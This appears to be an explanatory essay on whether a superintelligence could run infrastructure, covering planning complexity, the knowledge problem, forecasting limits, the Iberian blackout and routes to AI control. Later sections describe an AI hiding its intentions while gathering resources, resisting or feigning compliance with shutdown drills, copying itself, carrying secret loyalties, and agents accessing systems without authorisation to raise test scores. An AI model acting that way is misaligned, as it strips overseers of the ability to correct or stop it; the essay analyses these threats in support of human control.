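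This also limits what a superintelligence could add, since no planner could save more than $10,000 on that problem. A superintelligence could still save money by forecasting demand better or suggesting a new power line, because these change the problem. It might also handle details that operators usually simplify. For instance, operators often leave voltage out of their cost calculations and check it separately.

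Planning a whole economy is far harder. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long it would take, using the best guarantee for solving linear problems, the easiest kind. The number of steps is proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error that the planner will accept. If m grows in step with n, the time grows as n^3.5.

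The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Good commercial software could handle that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously rounded that down to one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With only 1,000 locations there are 12 billion variables, and the calculation takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long, which is roughly a thousand years for one plan.

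Accepting a rougher plan barely helps, because according to the formula, raising the permitted error from 1% to 10% only halves the time. Calculating prices and letting firms do the rest doesn't help either, because finding the right prices is as hard as finding the plan. Planners could split the economy into parts and optimize each separately, but all the parts compete for the same labour. Shalizi points out that a part which ignored the others would behave much like a firm in a market.

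The thousand-year figure is the weakest part of the argument. A large AI data centre does well over a million times as much arithmetic as a desktop computer of 2012, which would cut the time to under nine hours if its chips could share the work perfectly. They can't, but real problems are also often easier than the worst case the guarantee covers. How quickly the time grows with the size of the problem matters more. With a million locations instead of a thousand, the calculation would still take about 30 million years even with a perfect millionfold speed-up. Real economies also have fixed costs, such as the fuel for a half-empty flight, which make the problem non-convex and generally much harder than Shalizi's estimate allows for.

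Asimov's Machines, which plan what every factory makes, would run into this limit. A machine that ran only power, payments, transport and communications could avoid it, because firms and households would still decide what to make and buy.

### Knowledge

A planner also needs accurate data, and economists have argued for a century about whether a planner could get it. Ludwig von Mises started the argument in 1920. He wrote that if the state owned every mine and factory, nobody would trade steel or machinery, so they would have no market prices. Without those prices, planners couldn't tell whether a new railway was worth the steel and labour that went into it.

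Oskar Lange, a socialist economist, replied in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. They would set a price for a good such as steel, tell managers to treat it as given, then raise it if there was a shortage or lower it if there was a surplus. In an essay published in 1967, he suggested that a computer could do this in less than a second, and called the market a computing device from before the electronic age.

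Friedrich Hayek thought that this missed the main difficulty. In 1945 he argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who know the circumstances of a particular time and place, such as a half-empty ship or an unused machine. In his best-known example, if a tin mine closes, the higher price is enough to make people use less tin, and they don't need to know why it rose. Hayek also thought that some of this knowledge wouldn't exist without competition, because people find out what they can do and what they want by trying things.

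Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI changes the balance between central and local decision-making. Their slides for the paper begin from the principle that an organisation should put knowledge and decisions in the same place. When knowledge was hard to move, this often meant letting the person on the spot decide. A plant operator might know from the sound of a pump that it was about to fail, but be unable to explain how they knew. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, Goldfarb writes that AI makes such knowledge transferable to headquarters and lets headquarters process much more of it.

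Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with this, although firms can grow for many other reasons. They also discuss conditions that could still favour decentralization.

Their argument answers Hayek well where knowledge is merely scattered. With sensors and AI, a central controller could track every idle machine and noisy pump. The argument works less well where people have a reason to hide what they know. Suppose a city needs 1,000 megawatts and has two 600-megawatt plants with different owners. It needs both plants, so an owner whose electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour to produce can claim that it costs $500. A faster computer would still calculate the best schedule from the false figure. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way to deal with people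 who lie to planners.

Economists have designed auctions in which honesty is the best strategy, but such rules have limits. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep private what the item is worth to them, no trading rules can generally guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens, provided that both are free to refuse and nobody subsidises them. This result doesn't depend on how intelligent whoever runs the market is.

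A superintelligence could often infer what people didn't tell it. It could estimate a power plant's costs from fuel prices and the design of its turbines, much as regulators do now. It would be harder to tell how badly a family needed heating on a particular evening, especially if the family had its own AI to help with bargaining. Constant surveillance would reveal more, but only if people accepted it or couldn't prevent it.

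Today's electricity markets combine both sides of the old debate. Central software calculates the prices, as Lange wanted, but it uses offers from owners who know their own plants. Shalizi credits both Lange and Hayek with seeing that producers need continual feedback from what people do and don't buy. That feedback would still be useful even if one machine did all the calculating.

### Prediction

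A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones. Suppose a small error in measuring the atmosphere keeps doubling. Once it is as large as the ordinary variation in the weather, the forecast is no better than a guess. Measurements ten times as accurate extend the useful forecast by about 3.3 doubling times, because 2^3.3 is roughly 10. If errors double every day, that is 3.3 extra days, and measurements a thousand times as accurate would add only about ten days.

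This alone would let forecasters see as far ahead as they liked, given absurdly detailed measurements. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there might be a fixed limit, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread. Each finer level of measurement therefore adds less time to the forecast than the one before. If the first added a week, the next half a week, the next a quarter and so on, no amount of detail would extend the forecast past two weeks.

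The accepted two-week limit on weather forecasting comes from a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, who estimated that forecast errors doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the limit with GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast from the recorded starting state, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days on average, and every one improved substantially. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, some skill lasted for 33 days, and practically useful skill for about 27.

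Vonich and Hakim made these forecasts with hindsight, using the later weather to find the right starting states. They say nobody yet knows how to find such states in time to use them. Some of the adjustments to the starting states compensated for GraphCast's own errors. When they gave the same starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

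Vonich and Hakim think large-scale weather may really be predictable more than 30 days ahead. A sceptic could reply that the models are too smooth to include the small disturbances that ruin real forecasts. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines whether this sort of behaviour is a strength of the models or a flaw. Even if the optimistic reading is right, the result concerns weather systems hundreds of kilometres across and wouldn't help a wind farm predict a gust next month.

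Running infrastructure requires much less foresight than this suggests. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting when someone will open a window, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. Grid operators keep spare power plants ready in case their forecasts are wrong. A machine with better forecasts could keep fewer plants in reserve, and one that responded faster might need fewer still. It would still need some spare capacity to run the grid safely, and that capacity costs money.

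Forecasts about people have a further problem, because people react to them. If a machine that ran payments publicly predicted that a bank was likely to fail, customers would withdraw their money, which might make the bank fail.

### Shared failure

Infrastructure networks depend on one another. Telephone masts need electricity, and grid operators need communications to control distant equipment. In 2010 the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled two networks in which each node needed a partner in the other. Removing nodes from one network disabled their partners, which disabled more nodes in the first, and so on. A single network of the same kind would shrink gradually as it lost nodes, but the linked pair suddenly broke into fragments once losses passed a certain point.

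A worldwide AI controller would also depend on the grids it ran, because they would power its data centres. After a large blackout, the AI could need electricity to restart while the grids needed the AI to restore power. Engineers could prepare for this with batteries, backup generators and simple local controls that work without the AI, but they would have to maintain all of these.

The CrowdStrike fault of 19 July 2024 shows how far a shared mistake can spread. CrowdStrike, a security company, accidentally sent out a faulty update to the software it makes to protect Windows computers from attacks. The update made the software look for a 21st value in a list that held only 20, which crashed the computer. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft. Many crashed again whenever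 they restarted, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next few days.

Average failure rates can hide the risk of relying on a single controller. If 100 regions have separate controllers, and each controller fails independently on one day in 1,000, some region has a failure about every ten days, but all 100 practically never fail together. If the regions share one controller with the same reliability, the average number of regional failures is the same, but all 100 regions fail on the same day about once every three years.

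Infrastructure is easier to restore when systems fail separately. After the blackout of April 2025, Spain restarted its grid partly with power from France and Morocco, whose grids were still running. If a shared controller had brought down all three grids, neither country could have supplied that power.

A superintelligence might be far more reliable than this. If it failed a thousand times less often, the average harm would be much lower, and choosing it could be sensible despite the small chance of a worldwide failure. It could also test each update in one region first, as CrowdStrike now does, and use different software in different places. These measures would reduce the risk from ordinary bugs, but they would help less against a mistaken goal or a successful attack on the controller, because every region would share that controller. A few years of good service also wouldn't be enough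 to confirm a failure rate of one day in a million.

Separate controllers can work against one another, as happened in RAND's simulations when only some grid operators had AI. Independent controllers that follow a common set of rules, roughly as the internet's routers do, would probably avoid most of this conflict.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. It was Europe's worst blackout in more than twenty years, and the first there caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts that included regulators and was led by engineers from unaffected countries. ENTSO-E's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), attributes the blackout to a combination of causes and doesn't assign legal blame.

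The main quantity involved is reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid every cycle without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long lines that carry little current supply it. Large coils called shunt reactors absorb it, and so can power stations.

In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, power and voltage on the grid began to swing. Operators calmed the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France, but this left lines lightly loaded and raised the voltage. Then, from 12:32:00 to 12:32:48, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. They were operating at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed rose and fell with their output, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the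 reduction changed reactive power by about 100 megavars.

At 12:32:57, a relay disconnected a transformer near Granada. The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation and 165 megavars of absorption, so the voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later, relays disconnected another 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and then 928 megawatts in several provinces. Each disconnection raised the voltage at other plants and set off more relays. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. Automatic equipment cut off customers to stop the frequency from falling, but this couldn't lower the voltage and may have raised it. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

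The panel didn't consider what an AI could have done, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from the published findings.

| Cause | What a far better controller could have done | What it couldn't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Measures against the swings raised the voltage | Chosen measures with less effect on voltage | More plants able to damp swings |
| Few plants that control voltage were running | Ordered more to run the day before | The money to pay them |
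| Operators switched shunt reactors by hand | Connected more of them earlier | Automatic switching for the final seconds |
| Renewable plants kept a fixed power factor | Allowed for it in planning | A change in the rules and in plants' settings |
| Some conventional plants gave too little voltage support | Noticed and used others | Clear requirements and penalties |
| Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which plants disconnect | Aimed for a lower voltage | A stricter limit |
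| Some relays disconnected plants too readily | Warned about them, if it had the data | Owners willing to correct the settings |
| Small solar panels switched off unseen | Estimated how they would behave | Measurements, and rules for small equipment |
| The emergency plan didn't deal with fast voltage rises | Designed a better plan | Approval and installation |

Shunt reactors provide the strongest argument for a better controller. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected reactors earlier because the swings had sometimes pushed the voltage too low, and they didn't have time to reconnect them. A machine that predicted the voltage rise could have started reconnecting them sooner. Enlit, another trade publication, reports that the panel wants a detailed analysis of automatic switching for this kind of equipment.

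Decisions made the night before may have mattered even more. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that the grid operator didn't replace a generator that became unavailable that night, and that fewer voltage-controlling plants were scheduled than on any other recorded day of 2025. It also counts more than a hundred manual switching actions the next morning, enough to make the grid hard for people to track. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review by EPRI, an American research institute. Both own power stations in Spain, so they had an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's choices.

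In the last few seconds, intelligence would have helped much less. The panel found that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only automatic voltage control at power stations and in some specialised equipment could have limited the rise. Albustami and Taha used computer models of other grids to test how much fast control could help in such cases. They took 60 events that would push at least one plant past its voltage limit and looked for a response that would prevent any disconnections in the next second. They found one for 34 events, but in six of those the cascade still started later unless the controls supplied more reactive power. In most of the other 26, the voltage passed the limit before any equipment could respond. In one example, it did so in 5 milliseconds, while the fastest device needed 20 to start.

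The same models show how much depends on measurements. Albustami and Taha could show that 110 of 185 possible events were safe when they had readings from inside the plants, but none when they had only readings from the main transmission lines. A more intelligent controller might make better guesses, but it couldn't rule out a danger that was consistent with everything it had measured.

They also built a larger model that reproduced how the Iberian blackout unfolded. When the model's renewable plants adjusted their reactive power to the local voltage, the blackout didn't happen. This adjustment follows a simple automatic rule that needs no central controller and hardly any intelligence. The model isn't an exact copy of the Spanish grid, and its voltages rose more slowly than the real ones, but the result agrees with the panel's advice.

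A far better controller with the Spanish operator's existing powers could therefore probably have prevented the blackout, provided that it acted hours ahead and someone paid for the extra plants. But every day it would have had to work around rules and settings that made the grid fragile. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* notes that the technology for the recommended fixes already exists. Regulators and companies have to require and pay for those fixes, which they could have done before 2025 without a superintelligence.

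## How could control pass to an AI, and could people take it back?

People could hand over control gradually or grant it by law, a small group could use AI to seize power, or an AI could take control for itself. These routes can overlap. For example, an AI trying to take control would have much less to break into if utilities had already connected it to their equipment.

| Route | Steps | What would make it hard to undo |
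|---|---|---|
| Gradual delegation | AI gives advice, staff approve it routinely, competitors drop the approval, and employers stop training people for the work | Nobody left can do the job, and rivals would overtake any company that went back |
| Legal grant | A legislature gives an AI's decisions legal force, officials connect it to the systems it will run, and courts enforce what it decides | The law bars people from overruling it, or the people who could repeal the law depend on it |
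| Small group | A few people get control of very capable AI, use it in place of soldiers and officials, and take over the government | The group no longer needs anyone's cooperation |
| Seizure by the AI | An AI with its own goals becomes far more capable than its rivals, gathers resources in secret, and acts when nobody can stop it | It can defeat attempts to switch it off |

### Gradual delegation

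Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. People steer governments and companies deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Because institutions need people, they also serve them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs the police to cooperate. Companies need workers and customers, and about 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour.

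If AI did most of the work, institutions would need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that get most of their money from oil, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might have just as little reason to pay for schools or tolerate protests.

Competition pushes companies to hand control to AI. Suppose two freight companies use AI to plan routes, and only one has a manager approve every change. If the AI is usually right, the approvals mostly add delay, so the other company wins customers until the first stops requiring approval. Grid operators rarely have direct competitors, so the pressure on them is probably weaker, though regulators and customers still complain about costs.

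Skills may start to disappear before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in abilities they think AI will soon have, which would make replacing people more attractive. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a worst case, which he considers unlikely, where AI might overtake people partly because they had stopped learning. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which people who work with AI outcompete people who don't. If the AI distorts what these teams aim for, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing some of it.

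Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. If the state replaces lost wages with payments to everyone, people can still buy things, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up rich but without influence or, in the extreme case, unable to afford land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

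### Would everyone lose power?

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that humanity would gradually lose power to AI. If wages disappear, the income goes to the people who own the machines, so he expects extreme concentration of power rather than everyone losing it. He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would lose power by competing with each other if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it.

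Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either end with a few people in charge or rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be very good, and that a gradual problem gives people time to respond.

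Defenders of the argument can answer that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't set the taxes or decide how to spend them. An AI that faithfully served a ministry might similarly leave the minister with little to do but approve its decisions. But the comparison also helps the other side, because English kings lost much of their power openly, through civil war and revolution.

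In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) mainly criticises gradual scenarios for neglecting conflict. He says they include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process, such as organised resistance. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI exists. The local opposition that has already stopped some American data centres is a small example of what he means. Resistance makes a smooth loss of human control less likely, but it could still fail, especially against a state with automated police.

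### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and the government had given no details of human oversight. If his claim had been literally true, Diella would have chosen who built the country's roads and power lines.

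Diella had much less authority than its title suggested. It had started as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that the government was not leaving procurement to Diella alone. Rama said he wasn't delegating final decisions to it, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026). A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella.

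Even Diella's advisory role took time. In a speech published in the Albanian Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama described a new procurement system in which Diella would help with everything from writing technical specifications to evaluating bids, but people would still make the decisions. He said the government was now ready to start building it. According to the same agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year.

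Diella has no relatives to favour, as its statement to parliament pointed out, but the people who run such a system do. El País reports that prosecutors placed the head and deputy head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest, in an investigation into alleged bid-rigging and intimidation of a businessman. The allegations are unproven, but they show why it matters who can change the software.

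To tell whether an AI has real authority or only a title, it helps to ask whether its decisions take effect without a person's signature, who can change its instructions, who can overrule it, and who answers for its mistakes in court. Albania made an AI, Diella, a minister, and the opposition asked whom the police would arrest if it enabled a fraud. By Rama's own account, people still made the final decisions, so Diella was not in charge.

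### A small group that uses AI to take power

Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a 2025 Forethought paper that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They describe three main dangers:

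- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law.
- Someone builds a secret loyalty into an AI that others then adopt, perhaps in the armed forces, and it survives their checks.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A head of government could exploit the first danger while holding office legally, whereas an AI company's executives are better placed to exploit the other two. Control of infrastructure would make such a coup easier to enforce. If one group's AI ran the telephone network and the payment system, the group could cut off its opponents without persuading any engineers or bank clerks to help.

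Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers forbid their models to help with coups, let outsiders inspect the models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several parties. Militaries could also buy AI from more than one supplier. These measures resemble the division of power in existing constitutions, and likewise work only if somebody enforces them against the people in charge.

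The leaders of such a coup might lose power to the AI they used. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to check on it. They would therefore make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself.

### Seizure by the AI itself

Bostrom's 2014 book uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In his scenario, an AI improves itself until it is much better than people at tasks such as strategy, persuasion and hacking. It then hides its intentions while it gathers resources, and strikes openly only when resistance would fail. With no rival left, it could form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

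The argument depends heavily on a fast take-off. If the leading project is six months ahead and its take-off lasts a week, it will finish before the second project's take-off begins. With the same lead and a ten-year take-off, the second project is only slightly behind for most of that time, so its owners, governments and other AI systems can react. Bostrom therefore thought a fast take-off would probably give one project a decisive advantage and a slow take-off probably wouldn't.

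Even a long lead isn't always decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. Bostrom replies that an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back than a government. For instance, it wouldn't have to worry about voters or disloyal generals. But at first it would still need people to provide electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have to be patient or very sure of its plan.

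An AI could still seize control after a slower take-off if people had already delegated a lot to it. An AI that managed thousands of power stations with its owners' permission wouldn't need a decisive advantage in weapons to threaten a government. Many AI systems might also act together to seize control, even if none of them was far ahead of the rest.

AI agents accessed real computer systems without authorisation more than once in 2026, most famously in the attack on Hugging Face. Developers therefore can't assume that an AI will access only the systems they intended, or that a large group of agents won't work together on something nobody asked for.

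But these incidents are much weaker evidence that an AI could take control of infrastructure. None of the publicly reported cases gave an AI operational control of a power grid, a payment network or a railway. The Hugging Face agents were apparently seeking test scores rather than lasting power, and people found out and intervened. To run a grid, an AI would also have to keep it working and retain access after the owners tried to disconnect the AI. Damaging a grid is easier, since an intruder can cause a blackout without knowing how to keep the grid running.

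### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people to keep control because AI will spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that institutions and regulation make adoption in safety-critical work lag decades behind what the technology can do. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building useful products and from their spread through society. For example, a code editor can be a product built on the invention of a language model, but people and organisations have to change how they work to get the full benefit.

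Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, and think people can decide how much power to grant even a very capable machine. They expect more and more of people's work to be supervising AI, with tools such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs.

The evidence from infrastructure mostly supports them so far. Utilities use AI mainly for advice, and Albania was still preparing to build its new procurement system long after appointing the minister. Albania's prime minister wanted to move quickly and faced fewer legal restrictions than a leader inside the European Union, but the government still had to do the slow work of connecting records and rewriting procedures.

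*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but objects that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies or show that the effects will stay gradual. The objection is fair, because AI could help design better AI, whereas electricity played no such role in its own development. A more capable AI might also shorten the safety studies and software work that now delay adoption, although some tests would still take years.

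Kulveit and colleagues would add that competition makes it harder to use the freedom to decide how much power to grant an AI. A company can keep its staff in charge, but it may lose business by doing so. Slow adoption also offers little protection against an AI that takes access without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore gives the strongest reason to doubt a quick, voluntary handover of infrastructure and the weakest reason to doubt a seizure.

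### What makes delegation reversible?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment "permanent" only when people lose their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. By that definition, a city whose traffic lights depend on AI has not permanently lost control if its engineers can replace the AI next month. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that delegation could make control harder to take back, because it weakens people's skills, and people who no longer understand a system can't effectively challenge it. This argument is theoretical, but aviation offers some evidence that people lose skills when they delegate.

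**Retained skills.** The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves people with the hardest part, stepping in when something goes wrong. It also gives them less practice. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew put the aircraft into a stall, and it hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

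People who rely on automation lose some skills more than others. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic systems turned off. The pilots were rusty but could still read the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. This is worrying for control rooms, where nearly all the work is judgment of this kind. Pilots also have to take regular simulator tests, which many future supervisors of AI might not.

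A shortage of skilled people can build up without anyone deciding to cause it. Suppose a grid operator has 60 people who can run the system without AI and needs at least 30. If a tenth of them leave each year and it trains no replacements, it has 32 after six years and 29 after seven. If training takes two years, the operator has to notice the problem by about year five, when it still has 35 people, more than it needs.

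**Manual operation.** In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. They could do this because the substations still had manual switches and the crews knew how to use them. Skill alone might not be enough on a grid that an AI had run for years. If the AI's better forecasts had let the owners keep fewer spare power plants, people would need to restore that spare capacity before they could run the grid safely.

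A utility can replace an AI more easily if another company's system already runs part of its network. A contract with a second supplier helps much less if the utility has never connected that supplier's product, or if both suppliers license the same underlying model. To switch, the utility also needs to own its data and be able to move it.

To take back control, someone must have both the authority to switch the AI off and a reason to do so. An engineer who would be blamed for a blackout caused by switching the AI off, but not for one caused by leaving it on, will usually leave it on. The law can correct this by holding a named person or company responsible in either case and by protecting staff who intervene in good faith.

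On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending huge numbers of unintended orders to the stock market. Staff couldn't find the cause, and one attempted fix made things worse. The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. Besides writing a shutdown procedure, operators of AI-run infrastructure therefore need to practise switching the AI off while the infrastructure is running, starting with one region at a quiet time. They then need to see whether people and simpler controls can keep services running for days.

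These measures work well against an AI that is faulty, outdated or unwanted, but are less reliable against one that resists. An AI might cooperate with every drill and still refuse a real shutdown, and if it has copied itself to other computers, switching off one data centre won't stop it. The useful time to guard against this is before the AI has broad access.

Keeping the ability to take back control also costs money every year, while the benefits may not appear for decades. A company that pays 60 operators to practise work the AI normally does will have higher costs than a rival that pays none. Regulators would probably have to require the same precautions of every company, and run the drills themselves often enough to notice when a company could no longer pass.
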